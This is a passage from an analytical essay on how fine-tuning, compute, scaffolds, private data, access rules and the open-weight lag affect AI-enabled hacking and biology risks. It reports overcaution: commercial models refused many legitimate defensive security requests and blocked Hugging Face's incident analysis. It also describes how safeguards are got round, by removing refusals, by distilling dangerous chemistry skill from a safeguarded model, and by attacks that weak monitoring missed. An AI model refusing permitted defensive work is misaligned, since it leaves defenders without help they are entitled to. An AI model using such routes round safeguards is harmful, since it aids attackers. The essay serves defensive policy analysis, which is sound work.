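Wei and colleagues ran the agent once on 54 practice exercises and trained the model on its 33 successful attempts. After five passes through this small set, the model did better than the original on the 36 test exercises, whether it had one attempt or several. After ten passes, it did better on the first attempt at the practice exercises, but it solved fewer exercises on both sets when it had many attempts, because its solutions had become too similar. Yue and colleagues had reported the same kind of trade-off for reinforcement learning.

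By contrast, OpenAI's supervised training did not improve gpt-oss, most likely because gpt-oss had already been through far more training of this kind. The Princeton exercises were also easier, which may explain part of the difference. There were only 36 of them, so each counts for almost three percentage points, and a small difference in the Princeton results may be due to chance.

Wei and colleagues also explain why hacking suits self-improvement. An agent usually knows when it has succeeded, because it has gained access or found the hidden text, and success can be worth a lot of money. They distinguish targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program copied to the attacker's computer, from targets where failures have lasting effects, such as a login page that may lock the account. Against the second kind, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, on a copy or imitation of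 the target, and then succeed right away. Fine-tuning helps most in these cases, but it takes more computing than retrying because the attacker has to build a practice set and test several versions.

The company can spend the same $36 on its own agent, which can practise on the company's real systems, while the criminal has to guess what those systems look like.

### Filling a gap in the base

The best evidence that fine-tuning can open a real gap comes from models that missed part of a subject in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance*, discussed in the previous section, is one example. Another comes from protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study by researchers including a group at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.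 It left viral proteins out of some models' training data and later fine-tuned those models on the omitted proteins.

The filtered models were worse than unfiltered models at predicting viral proteins, and the difference grew with model size. Fine-tuning removed this difference. Even the largest model needed only 12 to 20 hours of fine-tuning on one chip, costing at most about $80, to match an unfiltered model at predicting viral sequences. Fine-tuning also made the models slightly worse at predicting other proteins, but in a model with 650 million parameters, this loss was less than a tenth of the gain on viral proteins.

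Anyone who did this would have a clear lead over everyone else using the filtered model, but only until others did the same, and the $80 cost would deter few people. These researchers already had the missing sequences because they had removed them themselves. For an attacker, the data could cost far more than the computing, as in *Deep Ignorance*.

Fine-tuning can also restore some knowledge of viruses to Evo 2. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, training the model on sequences from 110 harmful viruses that infect people made it better at predicting viral sequences it hadn't seen. The Centre for the Governance of AI ran its own test and found that AI coding agents now make this retraining easier for people who lack the skills to do it themselves. However, the Centre's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* rates the risk of misuse as probably low, because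 other public biological models already outperform the retrained Evo 2. The retrained copy is still more capable in this area than others on the same base.

The model may have had some of this recovered ability all along. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can persist in a filtered model and that common techniques can recover it. Related organisms share many features, so a model may learn something about viruses from non-viral sequences. Fine-tuning would then partly bring out what the model had learned indirectly and partly teach it what was absent. An attacker gets the same agent either way, but the distinction matters to a developer because deleting more data prevents only the second.

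### When fine-tuning gives a real lead

Malicious fine-tuning is most likely to put an agent ahead of others on the same base when the base had little training in the field, useful data is scarce, and rivals don't train for the same task. OpenAI's hacking experiment met none of these conditions, and a seven-figure budget couldn't make up for that. The model had already learned most of what the exercises could teach, the exercises came from public competitions, and security companies also train agents to find flaws.

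The filtered biology models met the first condition, and fine-tuning made them much more capable for very little money. Whether they met the second depends on who has the missing data. If the base model lacks knowledge of a field but anyone can download the training examples, the first person to fine-tune on them gains a lead of weeks or months at most.

The conditions could all hold for an obscure industrial control system. A base model's training data may contain almost nothing about the system because the manufacturer never published the manuals. A hostile government that had obtained the manuals and built a copy of the system could train an agent on both, while a small waterworks that uses the system would be unlikely to train an agent at all. In this hypothetical example, the attacker's lead would come from having the manuals and the copy, and from the waterworks not training an agent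 of its own. But the manufacturer has better documents than any attacker and could train a stronger agent for its customers.

Criminals may also hold data that others lack, such as records of which approaches persuaded fraud victims to pay, though banks and the police have some of the same information. There is no good public evidence on whether training on such records would make an agent much better at fraud than its base model.

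## What else can open a gap between agents on the same base?

Besides any later training, an owner chooses an agent's inference compute, scaffold, tools and information. Each of these choices can open a gap, and rules that bind only one side can too.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares a range of techniques for improving a trained model by their compute-equivalent gain. A technique with a gain of 5 improves a model's performance as much as training it with 5 times as much computing would. Most of the techniques surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much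 computing to train.

Davidson and colleagues estimated that when a technique for improving a model needed fine-tuning, the fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They worried that many people could therefore use such techniques to make a leading model more dangerous. The low cost also means that a rival with the same model can usually copy the improvement. The estimates were based on other people's published results, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single one.

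### Inference compute

Suppose the company and the criminal run identical agents, which solve a certain task in 5% of independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is about 40% in ten attempts (1 - 0.95^10) and about 99% in a hundred (1 - 0.95^100). The owner who can afford a hundred attempts has a far more effective agent, although the models are the same. A 90% chance of at least one success takes 45 attempts. If fine-tuning doubled the agent's success rate to 10%, that number would fall to 22, so at $10 an attempt the fine-tuning would save about $230 on each such task.

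Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misreads a program will often misread it the same way next time. With an α of 0.5 in the formula that Wallace and colleagues used to estimate 367 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 15% in ten attempts and only 40% in a hundred.

Success is usually obvious in hacking but not in other work. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that agents often produce a right answer in one of several attempts but fail to pick it out.

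Repetition is worth much less on a live system, where failures can raise an alarm, than on a private copy of the software. Suppose that each failed attempt on the live system has a chance d of getting the attacker noticed and locked out for good. The chance of success within k attempts is then

P(k) = p × (1 - q^k) / (1 - q), where q = (1 - p) × (1 - d)

With p at 5% and d at 10%, an agent has a 27% chance of succeeding on the live system if it can make up to ten attempts, and a 34% chance if it can make up to a hundred. The higher limit adds 7 percentage points on the live system, compared with 59 on the private copy.

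This calculation assumes that the target is monitored. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set AI agents to attack a copy of its own systems, and one basic commercial alerting product didn't flag any of their activity. If d is only 1%, a hundred attempts succeed 84% of the time, so poor monitoring removes much of the protection that a target should get from being live.

AISI has also measured how success in hacking grows with spending. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests that gave each attempt up to 50 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at that limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

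AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. On such a curve, an owner who uses ten times as many tokens as a rival would be about 18 points ahead. To gain another 18 points, the owner would have to use a hundred times as many tokens as the rival.

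A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the leading models, this was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. The capability gap between two owners' agents could therefore widen if the owners have unequal budgets and both switch to a better base.

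The research paper behind the follow-up, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covers 71 hacking exercises. All ten models tested on them were still improving at 50 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, raising the budget from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. The models received automatic confirmation when they had solved a hacking exercise, which is realistic for breaking into a computer but less so for finding the last flaw in a large program.

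McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget helped least on tasks where later steps depend on what the agent has already done to its surroundings. Breaking into a network is such a task. AISI found that no model completed all 32 steps in its simulated company network with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 5 million tokens use as many tokens as one of 50 million, but all ten would stop too early, so an owner who can't afford one long attempt would gain nothing from running many short ones.

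Large budgets favour governments and big companies over small firms and lone criminals, although criminals can use stolen API keys at someone else's expense. The writer Drew Breunig concludes that defence is becoming a race to outspend the attacker, and Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, finds this view consistent with AISI's results. An owner with money can catch up almost at once by renting computing power, but a small waterworks may never catch up unless someone else pays. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for utilities, local governments, community banks and similar organisations, and aims for them to use the access within six months. Subsidies like this can close a gap in computing, though this one also builds a market for OpenAI's products.

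### Scaffolds, teams of agents and tools

In May 2026 Microsoft announced a scaffold that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents to find software flaws. Some agents scan the code for possible flaws, others argue for and against each finding, and others then try to prove that a flaw is real by constructing an input that triggers it. The system was tested on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, where the agent receives the flawed code and a short description and has to reproduce the flaw. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), the system solved 88.45% of the benchmark, and the next entry on the leaderboard solved 83.1%.

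The difference is about 80 tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But it doesn't measure what a scaffold adds to a given base model, because the two entries differed in their models as well as their scaffolds. Microsoft used several models, and GeekWire identifies the rival it overtook as Anthropic's Mythos. A hundred agents also use more computing power than one. In the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, an elaborate agent scaffold had a compute-equivalent gain above 10 on a programming test but cost about 80 times as much to run. Still, Microsoft used models available to any customer, so its result is reasonable evidence that a good scaffold can make up for not having the most restricted model.

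Microsoft argues that the lasting advantage lies in the system around the model. It sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but it also says its engineers can switch to a better model by changing a setting and keep everything else. The owner of a good scaffold therefore doesn't have to rebuild it for each new base model.

An owner who runs many copies of one model can also collect the hard cases that any copy encounters, train on them, and send the same update to every copy, because the copies have identical parameters. This favours whoever runs the most agents. It works less well once the owner has trained the copies separately for different jobs, since an update made for one may not suit another.

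Scaffolds are software, so rivals can copy them or rebuild them from a description. For example, AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attacker's system appeared to be built on a scaffold made for security research. A scaffold that its inventors publish or sell probably gives them a lead of weeks or months. The lead may last longer if they keep the scaffold private, though a capable coding agent should make it easier for a rival to build something similar.

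Tools follow the same pattern. Many of the programs that security researchers use to analyse code and test networks are free, so both sides can give them to their agents on the first day. A tool opens a longer-lasting gap when it is a physical object, such as a working copy of a power station's control equipment, which a hostile government could obtain but few criminals could.

### Private data and knowledge of the target

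Microsoft's scaffold also had information that outsiders lack. The Windows source code is private, so base models haven't learned it from public text. In a first test, the agents examined an unpublished Microsoft driver (a program that lets the operating system use a device) with 21 planted flaws. They found all 21 and raised no false alarms.

Microsoft then ran the agents on old versions of two Windows components to see whether they would find flaws confirmed over the previous five years. They found 96% of the 28 flaws in one component and all 7 in the other. Microsoft credits part of the first result to a plug-in its engineers wrote, which can build a file that triggers a suspected flaw. The plug-in contains details of how that component lays out its files, which the company doesn't expect a general model to have. A criminal with the same models and scaffold would have neither the plug-in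 nor the source code.

Nobody has published a test of how much worse the criminal's agent would do, but the failures on CyberGym offer a hint. In 82% of the cases where Microsoft's agents looked in the wrong part of a program, the description was vague and didn't name the function or file. The agents had the complete source code but went wrong because they weren't told where to look.

The defender usually knows the target better than the attacker does, and can also build an exact copy of a system and let agents attack it, as AISI did. Even a well-funded attacker has to steal the same knowledge, bribe someone for it or work it out from outside, which could take anything from days to years. But whoever wrote the software knows it best, and that often isn't the organisation under attack. A hospital that runs Windows has no more access to the Windows source code than a criminal does, and depends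 on Microsoft to find the flaws. With open-source software, everyone can read the code, so the defender only knows more about how the organisation has set it up.

Attackers also have secrets, such as software flaws that nobody else knows about, including the software's makers. If others have a 5% chance each month of finding such a flaw, it has an even chance of staying secret for about 13 months. A shared base probably shortens that time, because agents that start from the same parameters tend to make the same mistakes and should, for the same reason, tend to notice the same flaws. If the attacker's agent finds a flaw easily, the company's agent probably will too, provided the company runs it on the same code.

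### Rules that bind one side

Developers train models to refuse requests that look like attacks, but defenders study attacks for a living. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests that students made while defending computer networks against professional attackers in an American competition. All of the requests were legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall. The rates were much higher for some of the most urgent work:

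| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading system logs | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals, so outright refusals were rarer than these figures suggest. The models are also old. The figures still illustrate how refusals make an agent less likely to complete a task with several steps. If responding to a break-in means analysing the intruder's software and then securing the system, and the refusals are independent, an agent gets through both steps only 37% of the time. An agent working alone may fail when a request is refused, whereas a person can rephrase it.

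The models refused 21.8% of requests in which the students said they were authorised or mentioned the competition, compared with 11.6% of other requests. People may be more likely to explain themselves when a request sounds dangerous, which could account for some of the difference. However, when the researchers rewrote the requests without these statements, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat claims of permission as a trick, because attackers make the same claims.

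Hugging Face ran into the problem during the July break-in. Its staff wanted to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant giving a model large amounts of real attack code. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face didn't know which model the attacker had used, but no usage policy had stopped the attacker. The company now advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

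Developers have responded with vetted access, which relaxes refusals for customers who prove who they are and what they do. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. In its examples, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a demonstration attack for a publicly known flaw. The version for vetted defenders wrote the attack but declined to run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialists with permission to test such systems, did both. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't intend it to be much more capable. Vetted access therefore gives approved customers roughly what attackers get by training a model not to refuse.

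Anthropic's ordinary models block most security work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which announced three levels of vetted access in October. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, requires individuals to show a government identity document, organisations to show their registration, and nearly all applicants to let Anthropic keep data so that it can look for misuse. The company aims to approve ordinary defenders in two days and teams that carry out authorised attacks in two weeks, although demand has made the second wait longer. Approved users may still meet some refusals, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its discretion. A security firm needs separate approval before it uses the model to serve customers.

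Vetted access therefore narrows the gap for defenders who apply in advance, though applying takes some time and means giving up some privacy. It does little for someone who discovers a break-in on a weekend and hasn't already applied.

Governments can also restrict a model. O'Brien (2026) describes two cases from June in the Associated Press article *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Anthropic took two new models offline after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic offer one of them to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. OpenAI limited another new model to government-approved customers and expected to widen access within weeks. A defender outside the approved group couldn't have bought either model at any price. Such rules bind only people who go through the developer,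 so they wouldn't restrain someone who had stolen the parameters. Laws also limit how defenders may respond to an attack, but those laws restrict how defenders can use an agent without changing how capable it is.

### When a gap lasts

A gap between agents on the same base model lasts only if the input that causes it is scarce, secret or legally restricted. Otherwise, the other side can buy or copy the input and catch up. Rented computing, free tools and published scaffolds give a lead of hours to months, at least between owners with similar means. An owner who can't afford computing can stay behind for years.

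Secrets can last a long time but end suddenly. Theft of its source code can wipe out a software maker's advantage, and an attacker can no longer use an unknown flaw once the maker finds and fixes it. Secrecy also has a drawback, since a company that shares its code with nobody can't get outside help checking it.

Legal restrictions tend to bind law-abiding people the longest. A company may have to wait for approval to use a model or do without it, while a criminal who has downloaded the weights can use it without approval. Restrictions favour defenders when they cover something a criminal can't get without passing a check, such as computing time on a monitored service or a laboratory order that the supplier screens.

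Even a short wait for access can decide the outcome of an attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spread through several of its internal systems in one weekend. Anthropic aims to complete its fastest approvals within two days, so a company that applied when such an attack began would get access, at best, as the attack ended.

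## How far behind the strongest models are those an attacker can retrain?

If the company and the criminal use the same base model, it gives neither an advantage. But if the company rents a closed model stronger than any available for download, the criminal starts behind and has to make up the difference with training, computing power or information.

Many defenders use the same base models as attackers. Hugging Face turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 when commercial models refused to analyse the July break-in. Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). If a company can use the best closed models, its advantage over attackers depends on how far the downloadable models trail them.

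### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights were published. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

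Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates from a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into its own index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applies Epoch AI's method to hacking alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares the length of the tasks models can handle, measured by the time a person would need. It fits a curve to METR's data and finds that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones.

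CAISI (2026) treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^-(θ - δ))

CAISI estimates models' abilities by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to five fields, and then checks when American models had the same ability. It used this method again in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The British institute, AISI, looks only at hacking. It gave models 70 short exercises and several simulated networks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and looked for the older closed model with the most similar results. It added a newer model in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

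| Published | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | All fields, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
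| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| December 2026 | AISI | Simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

In May 2026, CAISI's estimate of the lag was twice Epoch AI's. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and included some that no developer could have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, also found a shorter lag on public tests (4 to 6 months) than on private ones (8 to 10 months). Developers can tune a model towards a public test, and the test's answers may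 be in the model's training data. An attacker's target is more like a private test, so the longer estimates are probably the better guide.

A few months can mean a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5, a closed model, was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released at about the same time, which multiplies the odds by 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance, and if DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 should have a 61% chance.

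### Where the lag is longest

On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest closed models of the time, scored 80%. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, the scores were 21% and 57%. GLM-5.2 nearly matched Mythos Preview on mathematics competitions and graduate-level science questions, but both models scored above 90%, so these tests could not show much of a difference.

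Open-weight models also seem to fall further behind on long tasks. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking exercises but nearly seven months behind on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI considers the second figure weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short exercises.

None of these estimates covers dangerous biology. CAISI's biology test measures how often and how fully a model answers sensitive questions, but not whether the answers are right.

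Downloadable models lagged the strongest models at hacking by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and AISI's December results suggest that the lag has stayed close to the shorter figure from July. Downloadable models have still become much better at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as June's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones, although neither model completed the hardest. Hubinger's forecast that reckless latecomers would be too far behind to be dangerous looks doubtful if they trail by only about five months.

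### What the estimates leave out

Developers use their strongest models before releasing them, and they never release some of them. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and AISI says that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before selling it, its lead over the best open-weight model is three months longer than the published lag. The company in the example benefits from this extra lead only if the developer chooses it as an early partner.

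Other omissions make the lag look longer than it is for an attacker. CAISI tested the open-weight models as their developers released them, without removing any refusals, and AISI thinks its simple set-up slightly underestimated them. Some of the closed models ran with part of their safeguards switched off. An ordinary customer gets a version that refuses more, so they can end up with less practical help from the stronger model.

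Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that the average cost was $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker could therefore make about 45 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, which makes up for part of the lag on tasks that V4 Pro can sometimes solve.

### What keeps the lag open

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, while most of the leading open-weight models come from China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the American share of computing delivered since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and that this is about 11 times what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5.

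Training becomes more efficient over time, so the computing gap doesn't translate directly into a lag. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with GPT-5's 150. It scored 22 points higher than the original GPT-4 of 2023, which took more than three times as much computing to train. Later developers can use better methods and avoid experiments that have already failed for others.

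Models that attackers can retrain catch up more easily in later training than in pretraining. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that Kimi K3 was about six months behind overall, closer to the leaders in later training and further behind in pretraining. In an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says it kept the base model of GLM-5.2 for GLM-5.3 and that every gain came from later training. Part of that training was practice on security tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws.

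Barry's broader index still put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the strongest models in hacking, so CyberGym alone made it look closer than it was. But the index also ranked it first among open-weight models. A company with Z.ai's resources can evidently use later training to get ahead of others using the same base model. Z.ai then published the weights, which made the improvement available to everyone.

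Each new open release can shorten the lag, and governments could try to stop such releases. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Amazon released Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, on 1 December. Ergo was 175 days behind the leading closed models and weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its release added little risk.

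Mozilla also estimates that the length of task an open model can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But in AISI's hacking results, the lag barely changed between July and December.

### Stealing the weights

Theft of a leading model's weights could remove the lag overnight. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, copying would take more than nine days, giving the developer much longer to notice.

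A thief also needs the chips to run the model, which matters little to a government but could stop a lone criminal. If the thief keeps the copy private, other attackers remain behind, and the estimates above would not reflect the theft. Publishing the copy would close the gap for everyone. In either case, the copy would fall behind as the developer kept improving its own version.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

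Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, gives a developer some of a stronger model's ability without access to its weights. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that the stronger model's refusals don't fully prevent distillation from passing on dangerous skills. They asked a closed model with safeguards harmless questions from a related field and trained open-weight models on the answers. The open-weight models then improved on a set of eight tasks about chemical weapons. Their refusals had been removed before this training, so the improvement can't be explained by the models refusing less.

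Kaunismaa and colleagues measured the share of the capability gap that the training recovered. If W is the open-weight model's score before training, F its score afterwards and S the stronger model's score, then

share recovered = (F - W) / (S - W)

With Llama 3.3 70B as the open-weight model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the stronger one, the share was about 39%. The share rose when a more capable closed model wrote the answers and when there were more answers. Answers from more distant subjects helped much less. Training on textbooks, or on answers the open-weight model had written itself, gave no consistent improvement across the four open-weight models in the study. Kaunismaa and colleagues report in slides for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, that harmless material was about two-thirds as effective as openly harmful material.

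An AI judge scored the answers by comparing them, part by part, with reference answers. When human experts chose the better of two answers, the judge agreed with them 88% of the time, while always picking the longer answer would have matched their choice 72% of the time. But the judge caught only about half of the errors that the researchers had inserted, and a single error can ruin a chemical procedure. Recovering 39% of the gap in scores may therefore bring an attacker less than 39% of the way to the stronger model's practical usefulness.

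Even so, this is better evidence that malicious fine-tuning can create a capability gap than OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss, which produced little new skill. Here the new skill came from outside the base model, and the attacker needed only ordinary access to a closed model to get it. An attacker who repeats this with each new closed model should get better results each time without having to invent a new method. A defender could do the same, but has less reason to if they can already use the stronger model.

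Companies distil on a much larger scale to build better products. In September 2026, American authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article that AsiaOne republished. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

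Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents, and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In a 2024 project, university researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is being able to reuse one expensive answer many times.

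People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and the documents show that distillation is widespread but not how much ability it adds. Settling the question would require comparing two versions of a leading Chinese model, one trained with the outputs of American models and one without, which only the developers could do. Blocking distillation would lengthen the lag considerably if the official is right, but open-weight models would stay close behind anyway if the others are.

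### Giving defenders the stronger model first

Developers can use this lag to give defenders a new model before attackers have anything comparable. Mozilla began working with Anthropic in February 2026, and their partnership first produced 22 security fixes, in Firefox 148. With an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the number rose to 271 in Firefox 150, according to FoxxeLabs' *Mozilla's 271-Vulnerability Fix*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the more capable models and Mozilla's improved methods for steering them and filtering their findings, so early access explains only part of the increase.

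Anthropic found in its earlier work with Mozilla that defenders had the easier task. Finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 several hundred times, for about $4,000, to see whether the model could turn flaws into working attacks. It succeeded twice, and only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak extend this kind of work to other software. The vetted access described earlier also relaxes refusals for approved defenders. Open-weight developers can give defenders a head start too, but it ends when they publish the weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held the weights back for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime.

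### When the head start is too short

A head start protects a system only if defenders can get access to the stronger model, find the flaws, write the fixes and install them before attackers catch up. Suppose a comparable open-weight model appears after five months, and everything before installation takes two. That leaves three months to install the fixes. If defenders patch half of the remaining machines each month, about 12% are still exposed when the open-weight model appears. If patching half of them takes six months, 71% are still exposed.

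Browsers are closer to the first case because they usually update themselves. A hospital is closer to the second because it may have to test an update on its medical equipment or wait for a supplier. OpenAI wants utilities and local governments to use its subsidised access within six months, which is about as long as the lag. In *a year to fix security*, jyn argues that the main difficulty is now getting fixes installed, rather than finding and repairing flaws.

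A published fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 studied fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. It built working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with a weaker model can thus exploit flaws that a stronger model found, without waiting until open-weight models can find them unaided. Software makers can reduce this risk by publishing the fix and delivering the update at the same time, but that doesn't help users who postpone installing it.

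Faster discovery also creates more work for the people who install fixes. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a surge of critical flaws in October 2026 that strained security teams, and expects the number of known flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off. If a team can install 20 fixes a month and 30 arrive, its backlog grows by 10 a month, however long the head start is. The organisation then has to install the most important fixes first and protect unpatched systems in other ways, such as by disconnecting them from the internet.

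## If both sides are equally capable, does the attacker still win?

Suppose the defenders' head start has run out, and the company and the criminal now have equally good agents, with the same training, tools, computing budget and knowledge of the target. The symmetry argument implies an even contest only if both sides have the same task. But the criminal needs only one way in, while the company has to close every way in and keep its business running. Scholars of war and security use the term "offence-defence balance" for how much effort an attack takes compared with stopping it.

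An attacker can succeed without having the better agent. Suppose the company's software has 100 flaws and each agent has the same chance c of finding any one of them. The company searches first and repairs everything it finds. The criminal can then use only the flaws that the company's agent missed and the criminal's agent finds:

expected usable flaws = 100 × (1 - c) × c

If c is 90%, the criminal can expect to find nine flaws. The formula assumes that the two agents miss flaws independently. If they always missed the same flaws, the criminal would find nothing. Agents built on the same base model should fall somewhere in between, so a shared base helps a defender who searches first. If the company never searches, the criminal can expect to find 90 flaws.

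### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the optimistic case in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He expects many groups to build advanced AI gradually, and some of them to make it controllable. If another group's system goes rogue, he argues, people can use the good ones against it: "my smart AI police against your rogue AI".

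LeCun accepts that bad people will misuse AI but doesn't expect them to have better technology than everyone else, because breakthroughs spread quickly. Other teams reproduced AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, within about three months and without detailed instructions. Engineers change jobs and take their knowledge with them, and just knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. He also thinks a few companies controlling everyone's AI would be more dangerous than misuse, so he favours open models.

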